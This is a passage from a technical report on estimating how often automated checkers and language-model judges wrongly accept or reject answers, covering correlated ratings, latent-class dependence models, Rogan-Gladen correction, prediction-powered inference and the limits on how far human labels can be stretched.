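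All ten ratings come from the same judge, so there is only one *a* and one *r* to estimate, and the data for each item reduce to a count of acceptances from 0 to 10. If the ratings were conditionally independent, these counts would follow one binomial distribution for correct answers and another for wrong ones. Three ratings per item would then be enough to identify *q*, *a* and *r*.

The ratings were far from independent. On the balanced set, ten ratings gave less information than two independent ones would (see the section on audits). A judge that is wrong about an answer tends to be wrong about it every time. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. If its ratings were independent, it would accept a given wrong answer ten times out of ten with a probability of about one in ten million. If it instead accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers every time, one wrong answer in five gets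 ten acceptances out of ten. The binomial model assumes independence, so it treats these answers as correct and estimates *a* to be near zero.

The binomial model's 95% intervals for *a* missed the value from the human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the total error rate, *a* + *r*, in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points. More ratings do not solve the problem. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.9 between ratings of the same item, the estimate was too low by 22.5 points with three ratings and by 21.6 with twenty.

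### A repair with one more unknown

Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model, which gives each answer its own chance of being accepted. Among wrong answers these chances average *a*, but the judge may accept a few of them nearly every time and most of them almost never. The chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and one extra unknown, the correlation *ρ*, describes how widely they vary. The model reduces to the binomial one when *ρ* is 0. If *ρ* is 1, all ten ratings of an item are identical, so the data give only a pass rate, which cannot determine three unknowns.

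The extra unknown increases the number of ratings needed. Four ratings give five possible counts, and so four free numbers for four unknowns, but there can still be two solutions. Zhang and Martinez found this pair:

| Share correct (*q*) | *a* | *r* | Correlation (*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

With either set of values, the judge accepts 42.7% of answers all four times and 37.4% never, and the shares accepted once, twice and three times also match. A fifth rating distinguishes the two sets. Zhang and Martinez proved that five ratings are enough for almost all values of the unknowns, as long as the beta-binomial model is right.

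On real judgments, the new model's intervals were much more reliable:

| 95% intervals that contained the human-label value | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, balanced set | 0 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| *a*, hard set | 0 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| *r*, balanced set | 5 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| *r*, hard set | 0 of 21 | 14 of 21 |
| Share correct, balanced set | 13 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Share correct, hard set | 11 of 21 | 19 of 21 |

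Much of this improvement comes from wider intervals. On the balanced set, the average interval for *a* spans 53 percentage points, compared with 4 for the binomial model. An interval from 5% to 58% reflects the real uncertainty, but it will not help a developer choose between two judges. The correction is also incomplete when the correlation is high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25%, the beta-binomial estimate from ten ratings was too low by 1.6 points at a correlation of 0.5, by 10 points at 0.75 and by 19 at 0.9. Many of the real judges had correlations in the range where the bias is large.

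Seven of the hard-set settings failed for another reason. When the judges had no reference answer, some accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, so *J* was negative. The model assumes *J* is positive and therefore finds the mirror-image solution. Its intervals missed both error rates in all seven settings. In the other 35, they contained *a* in 31 settings and *r* in all 35.

A positive gap is not enough if it is small:

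| Acceptance gap (*J*) | Settings | Average error in share correct | Average error in *a* + *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 34 points | 62 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 5 points | 11 points |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 3 points | 10 points |

Estimates of the total error rate were off by 10 points on average, even for the best judges. A judge with a gap above 0.8 has a true total below 20%, so a 10-point error is more than half of that total.

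The judges' difficulty ratings did little to explain why they kept making the same errors on some items. The judges rated almost everything as easy. Their ratings accounted for at most 35% of the extra variance, and for less than 15% in four of the six models that allowed a comparison.

### What a few human labels add

If people label some of the items, the labels show the direction of the gap, so the model no longer has to assume that *J* is positive, and two ratings per item are enough to identify all its parameters. Labelling 10% of the items reduced the average error in the share correct from 12 points to 3 in the settings with a positive gap, and from 27 to 4 in the others. In three settings with a gap of about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items (five to seven of them) reduced the error from 29 points to 3. Where the gap was about 0.6 or 0.9, the error was already below 3 points and labels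 made little difference.

These results are somewhat better than could be expected in practice, because the researchers chose labelled items that had nearly the same proportion of correct responses as the whole set, which requires knowing the truth in advance. They also ran a simulation with 50 labels drawn at random from 500 items. At a gap of 0.2, adding the judge's 5,000 ratings to these labels reduced the typical error in the estimated share correct only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

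Labels did not improve the ranking of individual unlabelled answers. With a gap near 0.16 and 5% of items labelled, 6 of 15 fits ranked the answers in reverse, because so few labels were sometimes misleading. When a judge accepts correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, labels on other items cannot show whether a particular answer is correct.

### Models of dependence between different checkers

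The beta-binomial model suits repeated ratings because every pair of ratings has the same correlation. A test suite and two model judges lack this symmetry because the judges may share many errors with each other and few with the tests. Medical statisticians have developed several models for this situation.

The simplest approach adds a fixed term for each pair of checkers that may share errors. For A and B on wrong answers, the chance that both accept becomes *a*(A)*a*(B) + *c*, with *c* as in the covariance formula above. The chance that only A accepts falls by *c*, and so does the chance that only B accepts, so each checker's own error rate stays the same. But each term is another unknown, and a developer who doesn't know which checkers share errors may need two terms for every pair, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers.

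| Checkers | Free numbers in the votes | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with terms for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 6 | 63 | 13 | 43 |

With three checkers, even one dependence term is too many to estimate from the data alone. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, try to get around this by alternating between two steps. They hold the dependence terms fixed while they estimate the accuracies, then do the reverse, and repeat until the results settle. The procedure needs suitable starting values from outside the data. For two toxoplasmosis tests in pigs, they calculated standardised dependences of 0.33 and 0.49, where 1 would mean that the tests always fail on the same animals.

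A latent trait model reduces the number of unknowns by assuming that one hidden characteristic causes all the shared errors. In medicine this might be the severity of an infection, and for checkers it might be how convincing a wrong answer looks. Each answer has a hidden score, drawn from a normal distribution, and each checker has a coefficient for how strongly that score affects its verdicts. With five checkers, five coefficients describe all ten pairwise correlations. However, a single score cannot reproduce some patterns, such as when A shares errors with B, and C with D, but the two pairs' errors are unrelated.

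The multivariate probit model has no such restriction. It gives every checker a hidden score for each answer, and the checker accepts the answer when the score is above zero. Each pair of checkers' scores can have any correlation, so five checkers have ten correlations on correct answers and ten on wrong ones.

In a log-linear model, the logarithm of each vote pattern's probability is a sum of terms, with one term for each checker that accepts and another for each dependent pair in which both accept. This keeps every probability between 0 and 1, whereas a fixed term applied directly to the probabilities can make one of them negative if the term is too large.

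### What the simulations found

Simulations can test these models because the researchers choose the true error rates. Keddie and colleagues simulated 500 patients with five tests. Four were similar blood tests that shared errors, and the fifth, a bacterial culture, was independent. When infected patients missed by one blood test tended to be missed by the others, the independence model's estimates were worst for the culture. Its 95% intervals contained the culture's true specificity only 8.3% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the blood tests' sensitivity. As with checker C, the model counted the other tests' shared errors as errors by the independent test. A latent trait model that allowed for dependence between tests among infected patients raised the two figures to 96.9% and 95.5%.

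Allowing for this dependence when none existed reduced efficiency by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure it exists. Their most general model, which allowed for dependence among both infected and healthy patients, was less practical because between 3% and 13% of its fits failed their checks, depending on the scenario.

Keddie and colleagues generated their dependent data from the same kind of latent trait model they fitted. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) also generated data with correlations that varied widely from pair to pair. On those data, the latent trait model failed, sometimes doing worse than the independence model, while the multivariate probit performed best overall.

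The probit's flexibility did little harm when the errors were truly independent, provided the prior distributions allowed correlations of either sign. With 300 patients, the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity added up to 8.7 points for the probit, 8.8 for the independence model and 11.6 to 13.1 for the latent trait model. When the researchers forced all of the probit's correlations to be positive, the sum rose to between 12.1 and 14.0. If the true correlation is zero, that restriction can only push the estimated correlations upwards, even though it seems natural to assume that checkers never have negatively related errors.

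Cerullo and colleagues also found that the dependence structure mattered less when sensitivity was very high, because nearly every infected patient tests positive and the tests have few errors to share.

*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations based on real studies of HIV, childhood tuberculosis and visceral leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease), plus an artificial scenario with more dependence between tests. Log-linear models with dependence terms for the right pairs of tests had much less bias than the model that assumed independence, but they needed a lot of data. In the tuberculosis scenario with 2,000 patients, even the model that had generated the data overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 percentage points. This bias fell substantially with 5,000 patients.

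The researchers also tried including every pair, with prior distributions that pull each dependence term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked about as well as knowing the right pairs when the dependence was only among diseased patients. In the artificial scenario, including every pair meant 20 dependence terms for five tests, so there were as many unknowns as free numbers. With 2,000 patients, the method detected only 13% to 15% of the real dependences, and with 5,000 patients, only about half of the fits converged.

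### Can the votes show which checkers share errors?

With four or more checkers, a developer can compare the independence model's predictions with the actual votes. A common method is to calculate each pair's residual correlation, which is the observed correlation between the two checkers' votes minus the correlation the model predicts. A large residual for checkers A and B suggests that they share errors.

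Statistics meant to detect shared errors usually don't identify which tests share them. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, in which tests 1 and 2 shared errors on diseased patients and tests 3 and 4 were independent. Residual correlations flagged tests 1 and 2 only 12.1% of the time, and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 64.9% of the time. Two chi-squared statistics flagged the correct pair about 10% of the time and the wrong pair about 50% of the time.

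One of their scenarios shows why. All four tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity, so any two would agree on 82% of patients if their errors were independent, but shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The independence model reproduces this closely, at 86%, by overstating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2. To do that, it has to understate the accuracy of tests 3 and 4, and it predicts that they agree on 79% of patients when the true figure is 82%. The misfit therefore appears between the two tests whose errors are independent. When the researchers raised the correlation between tests 1 and 2 from 0.5 to 0.9, the rate at which the method detected the right pair fell from 15.3% to 9.2%.

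The residuals did work in some scenarios where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the other two. For example, when tests 3 and 4 had 90% sensitivity and specificity and tests 1 and 2 had 60%, the method always flagged the right pair, and the estimated error rates were unbiased. Two accurate checkers that fail for unrelated reasons can therefore make the estimates reliable, but a developer who adds a third and fourth model judge to a panel is unlikely to gain such a pair.

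Checking only whether the independence model fits overall is a weaker but more useful test. Residual correlations indicated some misfit in 74.3% of the data sets, and the two chi-squared statistics in 64.5% and 67.5%, so there is still a real chance of dependence when these checks find no misfit. Across all simulations, the independence model overestimated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 points, and by 40 in the worst cases. Its 95% intervals for those two sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients this fell to 5%, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

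### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

Even a perfect fit cannot prove that a model's error rates are right. In the halfway case at the start of this section, two explanations produce exactly the same eight vote counts:

| | Share correct | A's *a* | B's *a* | C's *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B share errors | 60% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All errors are independent | 61.5% | 1.8% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

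The other error rates are the same in both rows. Even a million more answers would not show which row is correct, because both predict the same votes. Albert and Dodd described this problem in medical testing in 2004, and Pepe and Janes discussed it in 2007.

Adding checkers can rule out some explanations, but several may still fit the data about equally well. Keddie and colleagues re-analysed data on 320 hospital patients in Thailand who had taken five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The tests were a culture and four blood tests. The table shows two of the blood tests, ELISA and IHA, and its rows differ only in where the model allows the blood tests to share errors.

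| Blood tests may share errors on | Infections the culture misses | False alarms, ELISA | False alarms, IHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patients | 39% | 3% | 13% |
| Infected patients | 40% | 3% | 16% |
| Uninfected patients | 26% | 12% | 25% |
| Both groups | 33% | 5% | 24% |

The independence model fitted worst. The last model predicted the data best and the two before it were close behind, so fit alone does little to decide among their estimates of ELISA's false alarm rate, which are 3%, 5% and 12%. The uncertainty within each model is also large. In the third row, for example, the interval for ELISA runs from 1% to 28%.

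A bad fit also doesn't prove that the estimated error rates are wrong. In the HIV scenario of Okkaoglu and colleagues, the independence model fitted badly, with a misfit score of 54 to 79, compared with about 15 for a good model. Its estimates of the error rates were still unbiased.

A developer therefore needs evidence beyond the votes to choose between dependence structures. Knowing how the checkers work can help, for instance if two of them use the same stored answers or the same language model. Human labels can help more, because they let the developer measure directly how often the checkers make the same mistakes. Without either, it seems best to fit several plausible structures and report the full range of error rates they produce, even if one structure fits slightly better.

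### Dependence-aware methods for model judges

Two ICML 2026 papers apply models of dependence to panels of language-model judges. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on an answer's true quality and on hidden confounders, other features that influence several judges at once. The paper's plain-language summary lists length, formal writing and a technical appearance as examples.

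The method starts from the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the others. It splits this matrix into a part that is mostly zeros, which holds direct links between particular judges, and a part that holds the broad patterns a few hidden factors create across the panel. For numerical scores, the method treats the strongest of these patterns as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

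For accept-or-reject verdicts, CARE uses the first part to sort the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. It then applies a more general version of the three-checker calculation, using averages of three-way products like *T*. With one yes-or-no confounder, such as whether an answer is long, this gives each judge's acceptance rate on four kinds of answer (correct and long, correct and short, wrong and long, wrong and short) and the share of answers of each kind.

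Error rates can be calculated from these numbers. If a judge accepts 40% of long wrong answers and 5% of short ones, and 30% of wrong answers are long, its *a* is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%. CARE can therefore recover error rates in principle, if the three groups are independent once quality and the confounder are known.

The method also has to determine which hidden factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation among judges. If a panel responds more consistently to length than to correctness, the method treats length as quality, and the estimated error rates measure how well the judges detect long answers. When the assumption is in doubt, they suggest using a small set of human-rated answers as a safeguard.

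*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses the Ising model from physics. It has a term for each judge and a term for each pair of judges, so it is the same as the log-linear model. The paper shows that if the pair terms are the same for correct and wrong answers, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence between judges. If the pair terms differ, the best rule must also consider which judges agree with each other.

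An extreme example from the paper illustrates the second case. Every judge accepts half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so each has *J* = 0 and is useless alone. But the judges tend to vote together on correct answers, mostly accepting or mostly rejecting, while their votes are split on wrong answers. Someone who knows this can identify correct answers by looking for near-unanimous votes in either direction, and with enough judges will almost never be wrong. A method that assumes independence can't extract any information from the votes. The researchers prove a similar result for judges that are each better than chance. There, the judges sometimes all lean toward rejecting a correct answer, and the method that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence that the answer is wrong.

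These proofs compare the rules when the true probabilities are known. They do not show that a developer could learn those probabilities from unlabelled votes, which is the harder part of estimating error rates.

CARE reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks, enough to lower an error of 20% to 14.6%. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report better combined verdicts than standard methods produce on three tasks (judging relevance, toxicity and summaries), using six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

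However, more accurate verdicts are only weak evidence of more accurate estimates of error rates. In simulations by Zhang and Martinez with a correlation of 0.5 and ten ratings, the binomial model classified 88.1% of answers correctly, almost as many as the beta-binomial model's 89.7%. But the binomial model underestimated the total error rate of 25% by 8.7 points, or about a third, while the beta-binomial model underestimated it by only 1.6 points.

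## How precise can an estimate be for a given number of human labels?

Human labels supply evidence that votes lack, but each one takes a person's time, so a developer needs to know how precise an estimate a given number of labels will give. Labeling more answers reduces sampling error but not auditor error. If auditors make the independent 3% mistakes described earlier, a larger audit only gives a narrower interval around the wrong value. Extra votes don't remove doubt about a model's assumptions either, as the halfway case in the previous section shows.

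The margins below are for 95% intervals and cover sampling error only. They assume that auditors make no mistakes and that the answers are independent.

### Correcting a pass rate

The running checker accepts 56% of its 10,000 answers, although 60% are correct. A developer who has estimated *a* and *r* can undo the difference by solving the pass-rate equation, *p* = *a* + *Jq*, for *q*:

*q* = (*p* − *a*)/*J*

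Here that gives (0.56 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.60. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

All three quantities on the right are estimates, and their errors carry through to *q*. Differentiating the formula shows by how much. If the estimates are off by small amounts Δ*p*, Δ*a* and Δ*r*, then

Δ*q* ≈ [Δ*p* − (1 − *q*)Δ*a* + *q*Δ*r*]/*J*

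Overestimating *r* by one percentage point therefore raises the estimate of *q* by 0.6/0.85, or about 0.7 points, and overestimating *a* by one point lowers it by about 0.5. The three errors are independent if the estimates come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

Var(*q*) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *q*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *q*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁]/*J*²

where *n* is the number of verdicts, *m*₀ the number of labelled wrong answers and *m*₁ the number of labelled correct ones. Lee and colleagues build their intervals for model judges on this formula, with small adjustments for low counts.

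Suppose people have labelled 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones:

| Source of error | Term inside the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 10,000 verdicts | 0.000025 | 6% |
| *a*, from 100 wrong answers | 0.000076 | 18% |
| *r*, from 100 correct answers | 0.000324 | 76% |

The terms add up to 0.000425. Dividing by 0.85² gives a variance of 0.000588 and a standard error of 2.4 points, so the margin is about 4.8 points either way. With 200 randomly chosen human labels and no checker, the margin would be 6.8 points. Running the checker on more answers would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of verdicts would only reduce the margin to 4.6 points.

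The same labels give much less precise estimates of the error rates themselves. If the checker accepted 5 of the 100 wrong answers, the exact interval for *a* would be 1.6% to 11.3%.

Dividing by *J* magnifies every error. The language-model judge from the MATH-500 table has *a* = 33.6% and *r* = 16.2%, so its *J* is only 0.50. With the same share correct and the same numbers of labels and verdicts, the margin is 11.5 points, much wider than the margin from the 200 labels alone. If *J* might be zero, the correction fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a *J* of 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, for the judge Mistral Large on one model's answers to biology questions.

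### Dividing the labels between correct and wrong answers

An equal split is rarely the best use of 200 labels. In the running example *r* contributes four times as much variance as *a*, so more of the labels should go to correct answers. Lee and colleagues show that when both error rates are small, the interval is shortest at roughly

*m*₀/*m*₁ = (1/*p* − 1)√(*a*/*r*)

For the checker in the running example, this means 71 wrong answers and 129 correct ones, which reduces the margin from 4.8 points to 4.5. The rule requires values for *a* and *r*, so the procedure starts with a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind.

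Controlling the split takes extra reading, since finding 100 wrong answers in the running example would mean reading about 250. The proportions in a simple random sample are usually close to the best ones, and they match exactly if *a* and *r* are equal. A random sample of 200 answers would include about 80 wrong and 120 correct, which gives a margin of 4.6 points.

An equal split can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone when correct answers are rare. On the harder benchmark, where 10% of answers are correct, an equal split gives a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 4.2 points from 200 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' rule and a random sample both give 3.8 points.

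### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction is worth making at all. They take a judge with the same error rate, *e*, on correct and wrong answers, an unlimited number of verdicts and a large random sample of labels. The corrected estimate then has a smaller variance than the human labels alone when

*q*(1 − *q*) > *e*(1 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)²

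The left side is the variance of a single human label, and the right side is the variance per label after the correction. Since *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 0.25, a judge with an error rate above 14.6% fails the test for every value of *q*. A judge with a 10% error rate helps if between 17% and 83% of the answers are correct. For a 5% error rate, the range is 6% to 94%. Outside those ranges, nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong, so a small human sample is already precise.

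In their simulations with *a* = 30%, *r* = 10%, 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, coverage of the corrected intervals stayed close to 95% at all 21 values of *q* they tried. Intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of *q* where the two kinds of error nearly cancel. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two models, the corrected intervals had coverage of 95% to 99% for six models. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

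### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction wastes some of the information in a random labelled sample. It uses the labels to estimate *a* and *r*, but ignores the share of the labelled answers that turned out to be correct. Prediction-powered inference uses the sample more directly. It starts from the checker's pass rate and adds the average difference between truth and verdict in the labelled sample, counting each as 1 or 0:

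estimate of *q* = pass rate + average of (truth − verdict)

In a random sample of 200 answers, the checker in the running example would reject about 12 correct ones and accept about 4 wrong ones. The average difference between the human labels and the checker's verdicts is then (12 − 4)/200, or 4 points. Adding this to the checker's pass rate of 56% gives an estimate of 60%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance. In this report's notation, with *m* labelled answers, it is

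*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + [*qr* + (1 − *q*)*a* − (*q* − *p*)²]/*m*

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the difference between truth and verdict. The checker in the running example is right on 92% of answers, so this difference is usually zero and its variance is only 0.078, compared with 0.24 for the truth. This lower variance reduces the margin with 200 labels to 4.0 points.

A poor checker can still add more noise than it removes. The tuned version of the method, called PPI++, prevents this by giving the checker a weight, *λ*:

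estimate of *q* = share correct among labelled answers + *λ*(pass rate on all answers − pass rate on labelled answers)

The adjustment lowers the estimate if the labelled sample happens to contain more accepted answers than usual. A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for the checker in the running example is about 0.81, which reduces the margin to 3.8 points. This table compares the methods for three checkers when 60% of the answers are correct. The Rogan-Gladen column uses 100 labels of each kind, and the others use 200 random labels.

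| Checker | *J* | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Tuned version | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.85 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| MATH-500 judge | 0.50 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge (*a* = *r* = 40%) | 0.20 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds generally. When the labelled answers are a random sample and both samples are large, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for every imperfect checker with a positive *J*. The tuned version has the smallest possible variance for accept-or-reject verdicts. In their simulations with both error rates at 40%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

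They also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges, and their *J* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. With a tenth of the votes (41 to 49) used as labels, the average 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 for the tuned version. By the ordinary formula, those labels alone would give a width of only 23 to 26 points, so judges this weak do not seem to have been worth using.

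The Rogan-Gladen correction's one advantage is that the labels can come from a set with a different share of correct answers, as long as the checker's *a* and *r* are the same on both sets. Suppose the labels come from an older set in which only 30% of the answers were correct. The average difference between truth and verdict in that set is 0.3 × 10% − 0.7 × 5%, or −0.5 points, so prediction-powered inference would estimate *q* at 55.5% instead of 60%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 60%, because it uses only *a* and *r* from the old set. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. A developer who can label a random sample of the current answers doesn't need this protection and should use the tuned method.

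### The factor-of-two limit

A better formula cannot make a few labels go much further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of randomly chosen labels by more than

1/(1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between verdict and truth. Its square is the share of the variation in correctness that the verdicts account for. Labels have to account for the rest, however many verdicts there are. For accept-or-reject verdicts,

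*ρ*² = *J*²*q*(1 − *q*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]

which is 0.70 for the running checker. Its labels can therefore be worth at most 3.4 times their number. With 10,000 verdicts the tuned method achieves 3.2, so 200 labels are as good as about 645 without the checker.

Dorner and colleagues then show that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The multiplier is then at most two, so using the judge saves at most half the labels.

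Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 50. The judge is most useful if it catches all 50 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 50 correct ones. Every answer it accepts is then correct, so human labels add no information about those 900 answers. Half of the 100 rejected answers are also correct, but the verdict does not show which half. Without the judge, the variance per label is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. With it, only the rejected tenth of the answers is uncertain, so the variance falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. That is 53% of the original, so the same precision takes 47% fewer labels.

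In general, the share that remains is at least 1/(2*q*), which falls toward one half as the model approaches perfection. The judge has made as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find, so even in the best case only half of its rejections are correct. Other arrangements of the same 50 mistakes are worse. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time here, yet it saves no labels, so a high rate of agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge is useful.

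The limit is looser for a more accurate judge. In general, the cap is twice the ratio of the model's mistakes to the judge's, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best make each label as informative as four. Test suites and answer matchers can benefit because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. But the benefit shrinks as models improve. The error rates of the checker in the running example give a multiplier of up to 3.4 when 60% of answers are correct, but only 1.4 when 95% are, because the checker then makes about twice as many mistakes as the model.

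A judge helps even less when it shares the model's errors. Dorner and colleagues consider questions with two possible answers, where the judge accepts a response if it matches the judge's own answer. If the model is right wherever the judge is, and on some other questions too, then the judge is also wrong on every question the model gets wrong. With only two possible answers, both give the same wrong one, so the judge accepts all of the model's wrong answers, and each label is worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge.

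Their experiments suggest that the limit is hard to exceed in practice. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the best possible multiplier was below two, often well below, for every pairing except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, it never reached two with GPT-4 as the judge. Using the judge's degree of confidence instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, to slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than its judge.

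The theorem is about the share of correct answers, *q*, not the checker's own error rates. It assumes that people label a random sample and that the method uses only the checker's verdict on each answer. Some later work has explored what happens when a developer chooses more carefully which answers to label.

### Choosing labels by score, and comparing two models

A simple option is to group the answers by verdict or score and label some from each group, as in the separate audits of accepted and rejected answers. In the running example, labelling 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers and weighting the results by group size gives a margin of 3.7 points. This is close to the tuned method's margin and requires no estimate of *λ*.

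Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much the same with finer scores. In three sets of human preferences, they divided each natural group of items into ten bins by the judge's score and labelled a quarter of the items. Adding the best fixed linear correction then reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because the bins had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

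More elaborate designs use the first labels to decide how to allocate the rest. According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how unevenly a cheap rater's errors are spread. Reusing the early labels can also make confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues did so on a task that asked whether sources supported a system's answers, the estimates often improved, but ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

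Comparing two versions of a system is harder than scoring one. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, shows that if a judge treats both versions alike and their variances are equal, its benefit changes by the factor

(1 − correlation between the versions' results)/(1 − correlation between the judge's errors on them)

Suppose a judge makes each human label worth two when you score a single version, a benefit of one extra label. The benefit can be smaller when you compare two versions. If their results have a correlation of 0.6 and the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.2, the benefit is 0.4/0.8, or half an extra label, so each label is worth 1.5. Successive versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which leaves fewer differences for a judge to detect. On real coding agents, Li found that with 80 labelled tasks, judges made the interval for a comparison only 5% narrower,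 about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

### Errors as rare as one in 10,000

Suppose the checker accepts one in every 10,000 wrong answers. The running example contains 4,000 wrong answers, so the expected number of false acceptances is 0.4. Most likely there are none, and even labelling all 10,000 answers in the example would not reveal the rate.

Showing with 95% confidence that *a* is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 wrong answers with no false acceptances, by the rule of three. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value would take about 154,000 wrong answers. If 40% of answers are wrong, 30,000 wrong ones come from a pool of 75,000. People need to read only the accepted answers to find any false acceptances, but with *r* = 10% that still leaves about 40,500 answers, or 675 hours of work at one minute each.

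The auditor's mistakes matter even more at this scale. An auditor with a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly mark about 1,200 of those 40,500 answers as incorrect. A second reader could correct these mistakes. But if auditors overlook the same subtle faults as the checker, they will find no errors however many answers they read.

The methods for estimating *q* do not solve this problem, because they save labels by relying on the checker's verdicts, which are in doubt here. Constructed cases can provide 30,000 wrong answers without human labels, but they may leave out some kinds of real mistakes. If they leave out a kind that makes up 1% of real wrong answers and the checker always accepts it, the true *a* is at least 1%, a hundred times the target of one in 10,000.

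An error rate this low would raise the running example's pass rate by 0.004 percentage points, which makes no practical difference to a benchmark score. A developer has reason to pay for so many labels only if a single false acceptance could do serious harm.

### What each method delivers

The table gives approximate results for the running checker, except in the last row, where *a* is no more than one in 10,000. The second and third checkers are the ones from the earlier sections.

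| Method | What it delivers | Human labels | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label a random sample | Interval: *q* within 6.8 points | 200 | Number of labels |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Interval: *q* within 4.8 points | 200, after reading about 250 answers to find 100 wrong ones | Number of labels; a small *J* magnifies every error |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | Interval: *q* within 3.8 points | 200 | Labels must be a random sample of the same answers |
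| Separate audits of accepted and rejected answers | Intervals: *a* from 2.8% to 7.9%, *r* from 7.9% to 12.5% | 800 | Few errors in each pile; auditor mistakes |
| Disagreement with a second checker | One-sided bound: at least one of the two is wrong on 10.6% of answers or more | None | Does not show which checker is wrong; misses shared errors |
| Disagreement plus an audit of agreements | Interval: the two overall error rates add up to between 22% and 27% | 300 | Does not divide the total between the checkers |
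| 1,825 constructed wrong answers | Interval: *a* within 1 point, on those cases only | None | Real mistakes may be harder to spot |
| Latent-class model with three checkers | Point estimate resting on an assumption: *a* = 5% if errors are independent, but 1.8% in the halfway case | None | Three checkers' votes cannot test the assumption, and intervals can miss the truth |
| Audit for very rare errors | One-sided bound: *a* below one in 10,000, if every check is clean | About 40,500 | Cost; faults that auditors and checker both miss |

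## Does an error rate measured today hold for tomorrow's answers?

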